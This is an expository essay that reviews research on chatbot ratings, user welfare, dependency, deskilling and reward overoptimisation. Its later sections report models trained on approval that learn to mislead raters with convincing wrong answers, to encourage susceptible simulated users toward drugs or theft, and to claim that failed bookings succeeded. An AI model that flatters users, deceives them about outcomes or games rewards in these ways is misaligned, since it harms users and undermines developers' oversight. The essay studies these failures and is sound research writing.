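The relationship between the early measure and the later outcome also has to hold for the new version. Suppose that for several years a company's chatbots became more popular mainly because they made fewer mistakes. Satisfied users would have received better help, and the company's records would correctly link satisfaction to better results in their lives. If the next version is more popular because training on ratings has led it to flatter people, the company can't use those records to estimate the value of flattery, because they reflect the value of accurate help.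 The same problem arises when a clickbait advertisement replaces an informative one.

A new system may also produce experiences that the records don't contain. If no earlier chatbot remembered its users or talked with them for hours every day, the company has no past cases of people who were highly satisfied for those reasons. A statistical model will still produce a forecast for such users, but the forecast depends on the assumption that they resemble people who were satisfied with something else. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted said that simple surrogates may do poorly for new products and radical changes, among other cases. They also warned that a surrogate learned from experiments with notifications could badly mislead a company that used it to judge ranking changes.

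Satisfaction could still be a reasonable surrogate for welfare when a change is small and familiar, such as making the same answers load faster, if earlier long trials of similar changes had found that satisfaction and welfare rose and fell together. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, though even a few are very informative.

Companies could also choose surrogates closer to the outcome they care about. For the tutor, the quiz taken without the assistant would probably predict the examination far better than a thumbs up, because it measures an early part of the same learning. The company would still have to compare the quiz with real examination marks at least once, and again if it changed how the tutor teaches.

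## What studies lasting weeks or months have found

A few groups have measured both what people think of a chatbot and how the same people fare weeks or months later. Most of their experiments last three to five weeks, and in some surveys researchers question the same people again after a year. Researchers can use these studies to track whether people tire of a chatbot, get used to it or start to depend on it, which they can't do in a study of a single conversation.

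### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Two randomised trials with 3,534 participants tested how people respond to a chatbot that behaves like a friend (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers varied a trait they call *relationship-seeking*. A model with this trait jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had personal experiences, and reveals more about itself as the conversation goes on.

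The researchers could have written instructions telling the model to be warmer or colder, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions. Instead they used a *steering vector*. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the steering vector, the altered model continues its calculation from

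*h* + λ*v*.

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. To find *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Training adjusted *v* until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

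At the doses used in the trials, the altered model scored within 2–5% of the unaltered one on most of 12 benchmarks. A developer with only those scores would have had little reason to think the versions affected people differently. One exception was sycophancy, which rose steeply with the dose.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses from −1 to 1, either emotional subjects or British policy to discuss, and a model with or without notes on their earlier conversations. About 90% of participants stayed to the end. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

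After every conversation in the main trial, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Each Friday they also answered questions about attachment. Before and after the four weeks they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and well-being, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

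| Measure | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 points |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intend to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
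| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Ratings from the first conversation accurately reflected how people felt that day but overstated how much they would prefer the friendlier models a month later. With each conversation, people rated the friendlier models about 0.17 points less engaging and the colder ones 0.19 points more engaging. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended too early to show whether it would.

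The early ratings were not followed by any improvement in health, or by any measurable harm. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the friendlier models could have had at most a very small average effect in either direction over the four weeks.

The subject of conversation made slightly more difference. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, those who debated policy did slightly better and those who discussed their feelings did about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing feelings failed to provide a benefit rather than causing direct harm, though they didn't randomly assign people between the single-session and month-long trials.

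People at first found emotional conversations more likeable and engaging than policy debates, but over the month they rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful. A company that repeatedly asked users about helpfulness would have had some warning.

A company that tried several doses and kept the most engaging would have chosen the version to which people became most attached, because engagement and attachment both peaked at a dose of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was as relationship-seeking as their model at a dose of 0.28.

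### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience (taking pleasure in it) from *wanting* it (being driven to seek it again). We usually want what we like, but one can change without the other. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year yet find it harder to go without one.

People can return to an app because they enjoy it or because they feel worse without it. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot on four evenings in her first week and would rate the conversations 80 out of 100. Three months later she opens it every evening because her flat feels too quiet without it, but she would rate the conversations only 60. A company that counted only returns would think the product had improved for her.

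Kirk and colleagues found signs of such a separation. While the friendlier models became less engaging, people grew sadder from week to week when their conversations ended. This sadness grew with all the models, but faster with the friendlier ones. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, so they weren't simply settling into a less exciting but closer relationship.

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had spoken to a model only once.

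This evidence has several weaknesses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and sadness at a farewell isn't the same as craving the next conversation. Users of friendlier models weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of colder ones. Participants were also paid to come back every weekday, so the trial couldn't test whether return rates rise as liking falls, though this is a plausible inference from what they said about their feelings and intentions.

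Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without becoming sadder to part from it. The remaining 23% liked it less but were sadder to part from it, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. For every 23 people who used a friendlier model instead of a colder one, about one extra person fell into this group. When the comparison was between emotional conversations with a friendlier model and policy debates with a colder one, it was about one extra person for every 11.

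"Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the researchers classified people by the direction of the change, not its size. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count. But a company could look for the same pattern in its own data. If the same users visit more often while rating each conversation lower, it shouldn't treat the extra visits as evidence that they are happier.

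### Three weeks of being agreed with

Collecting ratings over a longer period helps reveal later harms only if the ratings change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment in which ratings mostly stayed the same. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Every other day, those with an assistant discussed a personal matter with it, such as a relationship or a career decision.

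People found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it, and felt more understood. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant kept no memory of previous conversations. The other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. Judged by its ratings, the sycophantic version would have looked at least as good over three weeks as it did on the first day.

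By the end, however, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral assistant. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The difference alone can't show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or impartial advice raised it.

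Other results were reassuring. Compared with people who had the neutral assistant, those with the sycophantic one spent as much time with others, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less intellectually humble. The researchers also wondered whether flattery had turned people against the friends and relatives they were discussing. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict made participants no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This makes it harder to generalise from Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreeable advice made people less willing to apologise.

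The researchers' preferred explanation is that people came to compare others with the assistant. People with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant. With the sycophantic assistant, this gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked the narrower gap to lower social satisfaction. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign how well understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction itself.

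Side-by-side comparisons would not have warned of this. When 500 other people tried all three assistants without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

Yet some sign of the problem appeared after one conversation in another study, when researchers asked about other people instead of the assistant. The 592 participants discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, then imagined talking it over with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make this person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. A developer could add such questions to a short trial, but the effects were small and would be easy to miss without a fairly large sample.

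### A month with ChatGPT, analysed twice

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. According to the MIT Media Lab, the researchers wanted to learn how particular features and types of use affect loneliness, contact with other people, dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

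The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. It also reported that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did. These results held after the researchers controlled for how long people used the chatbot each day.

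That adjustment was a problem because the assigned version affected how long people used ChatGPT, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual in their group than someone who spoke to the expressive voice for ten minutes. Comparing the two means comparing different sorts of users, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

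The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes. Some may have used it more because they were having a bad month, and controlling for how lonely they were at the start doesn't rule that out.

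The time people spent with the chatbot would have been a poor guide to their welfare in this trial. They spent about 40% longer with the expressive voice than with text, but after a month the researchers could detect neither a benefit nor a harm from it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warned that the small average fall in loneliness they found over the month might have come from holidays or the season.

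In shorter experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, AI companions reduced people's momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. A conversation can comfort someone without changing how lonely they are a month later, so this result is consistent with the longer trials. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people felt better after talking to a friendlier model than to a colder one, but the advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better health.

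A second analysis of the OpenAI trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did find a change. The same 981 people answered separately whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, so they could choose both. Over the month, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

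The shift depended on what people had talked about:

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the researchers assigned the topic at random, the contrast between groups is better evidence than the overall rise. It is still imperfect, because they had to exclude many of the 2,539 enrolled participants for using the chatbot too little or missing surveys. The groups also differed from the start, although Shi and colleagues adjusted for that.

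This shift may not be a harm. At the end of the trial, 72.3% of people in the personal group would still choose a human, and some may have discovered a useful source of support. Shi and colleagues asked about preferences but did not record whom people later turned to. If these preferences lead people to confide in friends less often, the effects on friendships would probably take more than a month to appear.

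Shi and colleagues also found that ratings partly reflect what people wanted before a conversation began. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. People who wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation well above conversations with a human. People who wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated it no higher than others rated the humans. Yet a language model's empathy grades for the AI's replies did not differ between the two groups that talked with the AI.

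Even so, people in both groups became more likely to choose AI next time if they had just talked to one. Overall, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI would choose AI for future conversations, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. People also came away thinking AI was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, so their preference need not be a compulsion. But a developer couldn't have predicted the shift from the ratings alone.

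### Skills measured without the tool

Performing well with an assistant doesn't show how well someone would do without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with one designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All the pupils then took an exam without help.

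During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the group without AI, but they scored 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the group without AI during practice and about the same as that group in the exam. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

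This resembles the tutoring case at the start, except that each examination came straight after the practice, in the same session, rather than three months later. The researchers found the harm quickly because they took the tool away and tested the pupils. They didn't establish how long the loss would last, or whether pupils would make it up before an examination that mattered. Changing the design to give hints removed most of the damage, which is a reason not to blame chatbots in general.

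Professionals may lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

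If the software caused that fall, the harm would be serious and hard to detect, because doctors could like the tool and find more adenomas while using it, and patients would not know what a doctor had missed. But the study is observational. It had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. A stronger study would randomly assign which centres get the software first, then test the doctors at all of them without it.

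*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment.

### People who answer again after a year

Suh and colleagues went back to people from a five-week experiment in 2024, in which 89 people used an AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day and 60 others carried on as normal. The daily users became more attached to the AI and more satisfied with it, but neither group reported becoming more dependent. From these results alone, a company could reasonably have concluded that people liked the product and that it was safe.

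A year later, 114 of them answered questions about *problematic use*, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. People who, at the end of the experiment, had reported stronger motives for using AI tended to score higher, whatever the motive. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties explained most of this link, and how often people used it explained much less, even among people whose original motive was practical.

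If this holds up in larger samples, asking people why they use an assistant could be more informative than counting their visits. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end of the study. Some of the highly motivated people may already have had a problem in 2024, in which case their motives were part of the problem rather than a predictor of it.

People who answer a second survey may also differ from those who don't. In *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, most of those who didn't answer again had left the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. The most intensive chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to answer the second survey.

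Averages can mislead when some people stop answering a survey. Suppose 500 users rate their well-being at 6 and another 500 rate it at 4, for an average of 5. A year later nobody's well-being has changed, but only 150 of the happier group and 250 of the unhappier group answer. The average is now (150 × 6 + 250 × 4) / 400 = 4.75, so a year of using the product would appear to have made people less happy. If more of the unhappier group had stopped answering instead, the average could have hidden a real decline.

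Participants were self-selected before the first survey, because they had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. About half had used it for over a year. This excluded people who had disliked it and left in the first week, as well as those who had quit after a bad experience. We expect the remaining users to be more satisfied, on average, than everyone who had ever signed up.

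After adjusting for which participants returned for the follow-up, the researchers found that people who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to use them heavily a year later, and that this later use was associated with lower well-being. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for most of the association between later use and lower well-being. But the follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't establish which came first. For example, someone who loses a partner might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

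### From four weeks to several years

Participants in both trials spent fairly little time using AI. Kirk and colleagues arranged conversations totaling about two to three and a half hours over four weeks, and the average participant in the OpenAI trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT. Some people in The New York Times' reporting on mental health crises used ChatGPT for longer than that in a day. Both trials provide evidence about short daily conversations, but not much about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

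A slow effect could also be too small to detect in a month. Suppose an assistant lowered its users' emotional health by 0.02 standard deviations every month. A one-month trial with a margin of error of 0.05 would probably not detect the change, but after two years the loss would be 0.48, which most people would consider substantial. A null result over four weeks is therefore compatible with either a slow decline like this or no effect.

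Findings of harm from short trials are just as hard to extrapolate to longer periods. People who were sad to lose a chatbot when a trial ended may have forgotten it a week later, and people who became less satisfied with their friends may adjust once the assistant is no longer new. An effect can even reverse over time, as one did in Facebook's two-year experiment with its feed.

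## What happens to user ratings when models are trained on them

Most of the studies above observed people's ratings without training a model on them. Developers do train on ratings, and this can stop the ratings from indicating what they used to. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose an assistant's replies have two qualities, substance and flattery. Users' ratings equal substance plus flattery, but users' welfare equals substance minus half of flattery. Adding a unit of substance takes three units of training effort, because the model has to get better at the task, and adding a unit of flattery takes one.

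| Three units of effort spent on | Change in substance | Change in flattery | Change in rating | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Flattery | 0 | +3 | +3 | −1.5 |

If the developer rewards only the user rating, training will push the model towards flattery, even if nobody intends it, because flattery is the easier way to raise the rating.

The same rating could have predicted welfare well before anyone trained on it. If the developer had looked at many older models whose substance and flattery varied independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the correlation between rating and welfare would have been about 0.76. That figure would be accurate for those models, but it depends on how they differed from one another. Training on the rating is likely to make the next model differ in another way, because training favors whatever raises the rating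 most easily.

Training may also raise welfare before lowering it. If the model starts with some simple faults, the first unit of substance might take only half a unit of effort. Training would fix those faults first, and welfare would rise by 1. Further training would then increase flattery. After two more units of effort, the rating would be 3 points above its starting level, and welfare would be back where it began.

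When a model is trained on user ratings, replies that were once too rare to matter can become common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model gives each of two ordinary replies 49% of the time and a bad reply 2% of the time. The bad reply gets the highest reward because of a feature unrelated to quality. In ordinary use, reward and quality are positively correlated, because the better of the two ordinary replies gets a higher reward than the other. But strong training on the reward shifts the model towards the bad reply.

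This outcome isn't inevitable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical results showing that it depends on how common extreme errors are relative to extreme quality. A reply can get a very high score because it is very good or because the measure greatly overrates it. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, selecting the highest-scoring replies keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection stops helping and then does harm.

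### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller preference models on most of those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to score the resulting replies.

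They needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every reply is as likely as before and grows as the model favours replies that it used to give rarely. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-N sampling, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

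*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model. α is how much each step away from the start would gain without any erosion, and β is how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-N sampling would reach its highest gain, 1.25, at *d* = 2.5 and lose all of it by *d* = 5. Over the same range, the score a developer would normally see, which comes from the smaller preference model, keeps rising.

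The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger preference models and more training data reduced the decline. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep a model near its starting point, had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies that differed from those the preference model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. They had seen models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

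A reward can diverge from users' welfare because the preference model imitates ratings imperfectly, or because the ratings themselves don't reflect what is good for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measured only the first problem. In the worked example, even a preference model that copied users' ratings perfectly would reward flattery.

Later work has largely confirmed the curve for the first gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate preference model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

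Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit, so moving the model further from its start is useful only if there is enough data to support it. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model again stood in for people. It implies that data helps very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log *M*, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

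### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the second gap with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's preferences. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Both tasks have correct answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was right.

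For the questions, the researchers tried two preference models, a general one built from votes on Arena and one built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

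| Task and reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific preference model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being careless. Those programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and their mistakes misled people far less often.

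These results look weaker now than they did in 2024. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut each story short, leaving about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The preference models never received the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the version with the general preference model, using a newer language model and full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

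Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. For the programs, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is less damaging. Wen and colleagues told them that the preference models' information was limited by design. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces the behaviour.

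The worked example suggests why the missing text mattered so much. A model that can't read the story can't learn to answer more accurately, so training can raise the reward only by making its answers more persuasive. With the full story, the model can feasibly learn to give the right answer. Training on approval is therefore most likely to produce convincing errors when the model can't do the task and the rater can't check the answer. Personal advice often comes close to this, because nobody can check during the conversation whether leaving a husband will turn out well.

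### Harm to a few susceptible users

Training on ratings can also concentrate harm on a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, these users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs or stealing.

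The researchers made some of these users susceptible, meaning these users gave a thumbs up when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An average approval rating would conceal this harm. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users give a thumbs up 80% of the time, before and after training. The other 20 are susceptible, and their approval rises from 30% to 90% once the chatbot starts encouraging them. Overall approval rises from 79.0% to 80.2%, so the harm to those 20 people looks like a small improvement. Benchmarks didn't reveal the harm either, because with 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from the original model's.

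The researchers decided how the susceptible users would rate, so the experiment shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how common they are. In a real case since then, user feedback probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic through a reward based on thumbs ratings, but there is no evidence from that case that the model singled out susceptible people.

Later work more directly supports another of the team's findings. In a separate set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model every night on the day's work that users seemed to approve of. In customer-service tasks where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the job was done, 80% of the training data consisted of failed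 attempts for which customers had thanked the model. Their gratitude was sincere, and the software that interpreted their reactions had classified it correctly.

In shopping tasks, where the simulated users knew the outcome, the results depended on how the software interpreted polite replies. One version counted a polite "thanks for trying" as success, and three of its five models collapsed after the first night's training. Another version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed close to those trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they did no better than models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes this slower decline to the stricter version accepting too few lessons.

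### Asking again once the outcome is known

If people give inaccurate ratings because they can't foresee the outcome, a developer could show them the outcome before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has to ask the chatbot which ones have it. A language model played the customer. In ordinary training, it rated the conversation right after choosing, while in *hindsight* training it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.

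Deployed assistants would often have to use a predicted outcome because the real one takes too long to observe. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect prediction helps if the system making it doesn't see the chatbot's advice. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but it can't change a forecast made without access to what it said.

They then tested one model of each kind on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Utility ran from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, and buying nothing scored 0.

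| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a developer deciding which model to release, because the two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical even though one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not among those who used the harmful one. Training on hindsight therefore also made immediate ratings more informative.

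This is the best result for any of the remedies, but the task suits the method unusually well. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the participants found out within minutes. The researchers set the participants' requirements and prepared the questions and answers they chose from. The method would work for a cumulative harm only if somebody knew enough about the harm to simulate it. If a simulator doesn't predict that pupils will forget how to solve equations, people rating a mathematics tutor can't learn about that harm from the simulation.

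Anderson and colleagues argue that labels from a single session push models towards agreement and validation, even when someone would benefit more from discomfort or disagreement. They want companies to train on people's real later outcomes, which would avoid that problem but require a much longer wait.

### Rewards drawn from written principles

A developer can write down how the model should behave and have another model grade replies against that description. In principle, the reward then no longer depends on the user's mood, but there is little evidence that this works against harms that appear only after deployment.

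OpenAI considers whether replies follow its Model Spec when it chooses reward signals, but this didn't prevent the sycophancy of the April 2025 update. That is one failure in a system with several rewards, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether the update would have been worse without the Model Spec.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They gave a second model a list of principles and had it remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They also tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a five-point harm scale, and using the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, with questions that break no obvious rule, such as "are you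 sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

The filters recognised most of the harmful therapy conversations, but borderline cases got through, and the model could still learn from them to encourage susceptible users. A grader that applies written principles is also an imperfect measure, so we should expect it to fail in much the same way as a preference model if a developer optimises against it hard enough.

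### Keeping some signals out of training

A developer can avoid training on a signal so that it remains useful as a check. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that without such a check, developers would miss the decline that Gao and colleagues found. During training, developers usually watch the reward and the KL divergence, and both can look fine while quality falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly advises checking the final model against human judgments not used in training.

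The experiments offer some support. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold score could reveal the decline because the language model was never optimised against it directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues accidentally showed the opposite when they mixed standard safety data into training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, which would have made the model look safer.

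Neither study compared developers who hold a signal back with developers who don't. The gold score was also correct by definition, unlike any real check. If the people who provide the held-back judgments are as easily flattered as the users, they will approve the same bad replies. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that developers who look over a few examples themselves can be misled.

Using a held-back measure to choose between versions also makes it somewhat less independent, because choosing is a mild form of optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N sampling gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. A company that compares a few finished models on a held-back measure therefore weakens that measure much less than one that trains on it.

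### Ratings as one signal among several

Few developers propose to train on user ratings alone, so some of these experiments test an extreme case. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant partly on predicted heart reactions, recommend combining these predictions with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety. They write that using the predictions alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

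They also report that the first gap was small in practice. Across ten past updates, the rate of hearts their model predicted had a 0.95 correlation with the actual rate. This is good evidence that training on a rating doesn't always quickly make a preference model useless for predicting it. The correlation doesn't measure the second gap, because a model can predict hearts well whether or not hearts indicate that someone is better off.

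The worked example shows how far other signals can help. Suppose the developer adds a check that measures substance alone, and gives ratings a weight of *w* and the check a weight of 1 − *w*. The total reward is then

*w* × (substance + flattery) + (1 − *w*) × substance = substance + *w* × flattery.

A unit of effort adds one third of a point if it goes into substance and *w* points, where *w* is the weight on ratings, if it goes into flattery. Training will therefore favour substance only if *w* is less than one third. So the reply is right that ratings can be safe in a mixture, but the safe weight depends on how easily the model can learn to flatter, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

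OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer can read the conversations behind those ratings and fix any problems they reveal, without rewarding the model for a thumbs-up.

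## What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark score usually doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the answers, so it avoids some of the problems with ratings. But a developer can run a benchmark honestly, calculate the score correctly, and still release a model that harms people later.

### Good medical answers that didn't reach the public

A benchmark question normally contains everything needed to answer it, but someone who feels ill may not know which symptoms matter and may leave out the most important one.

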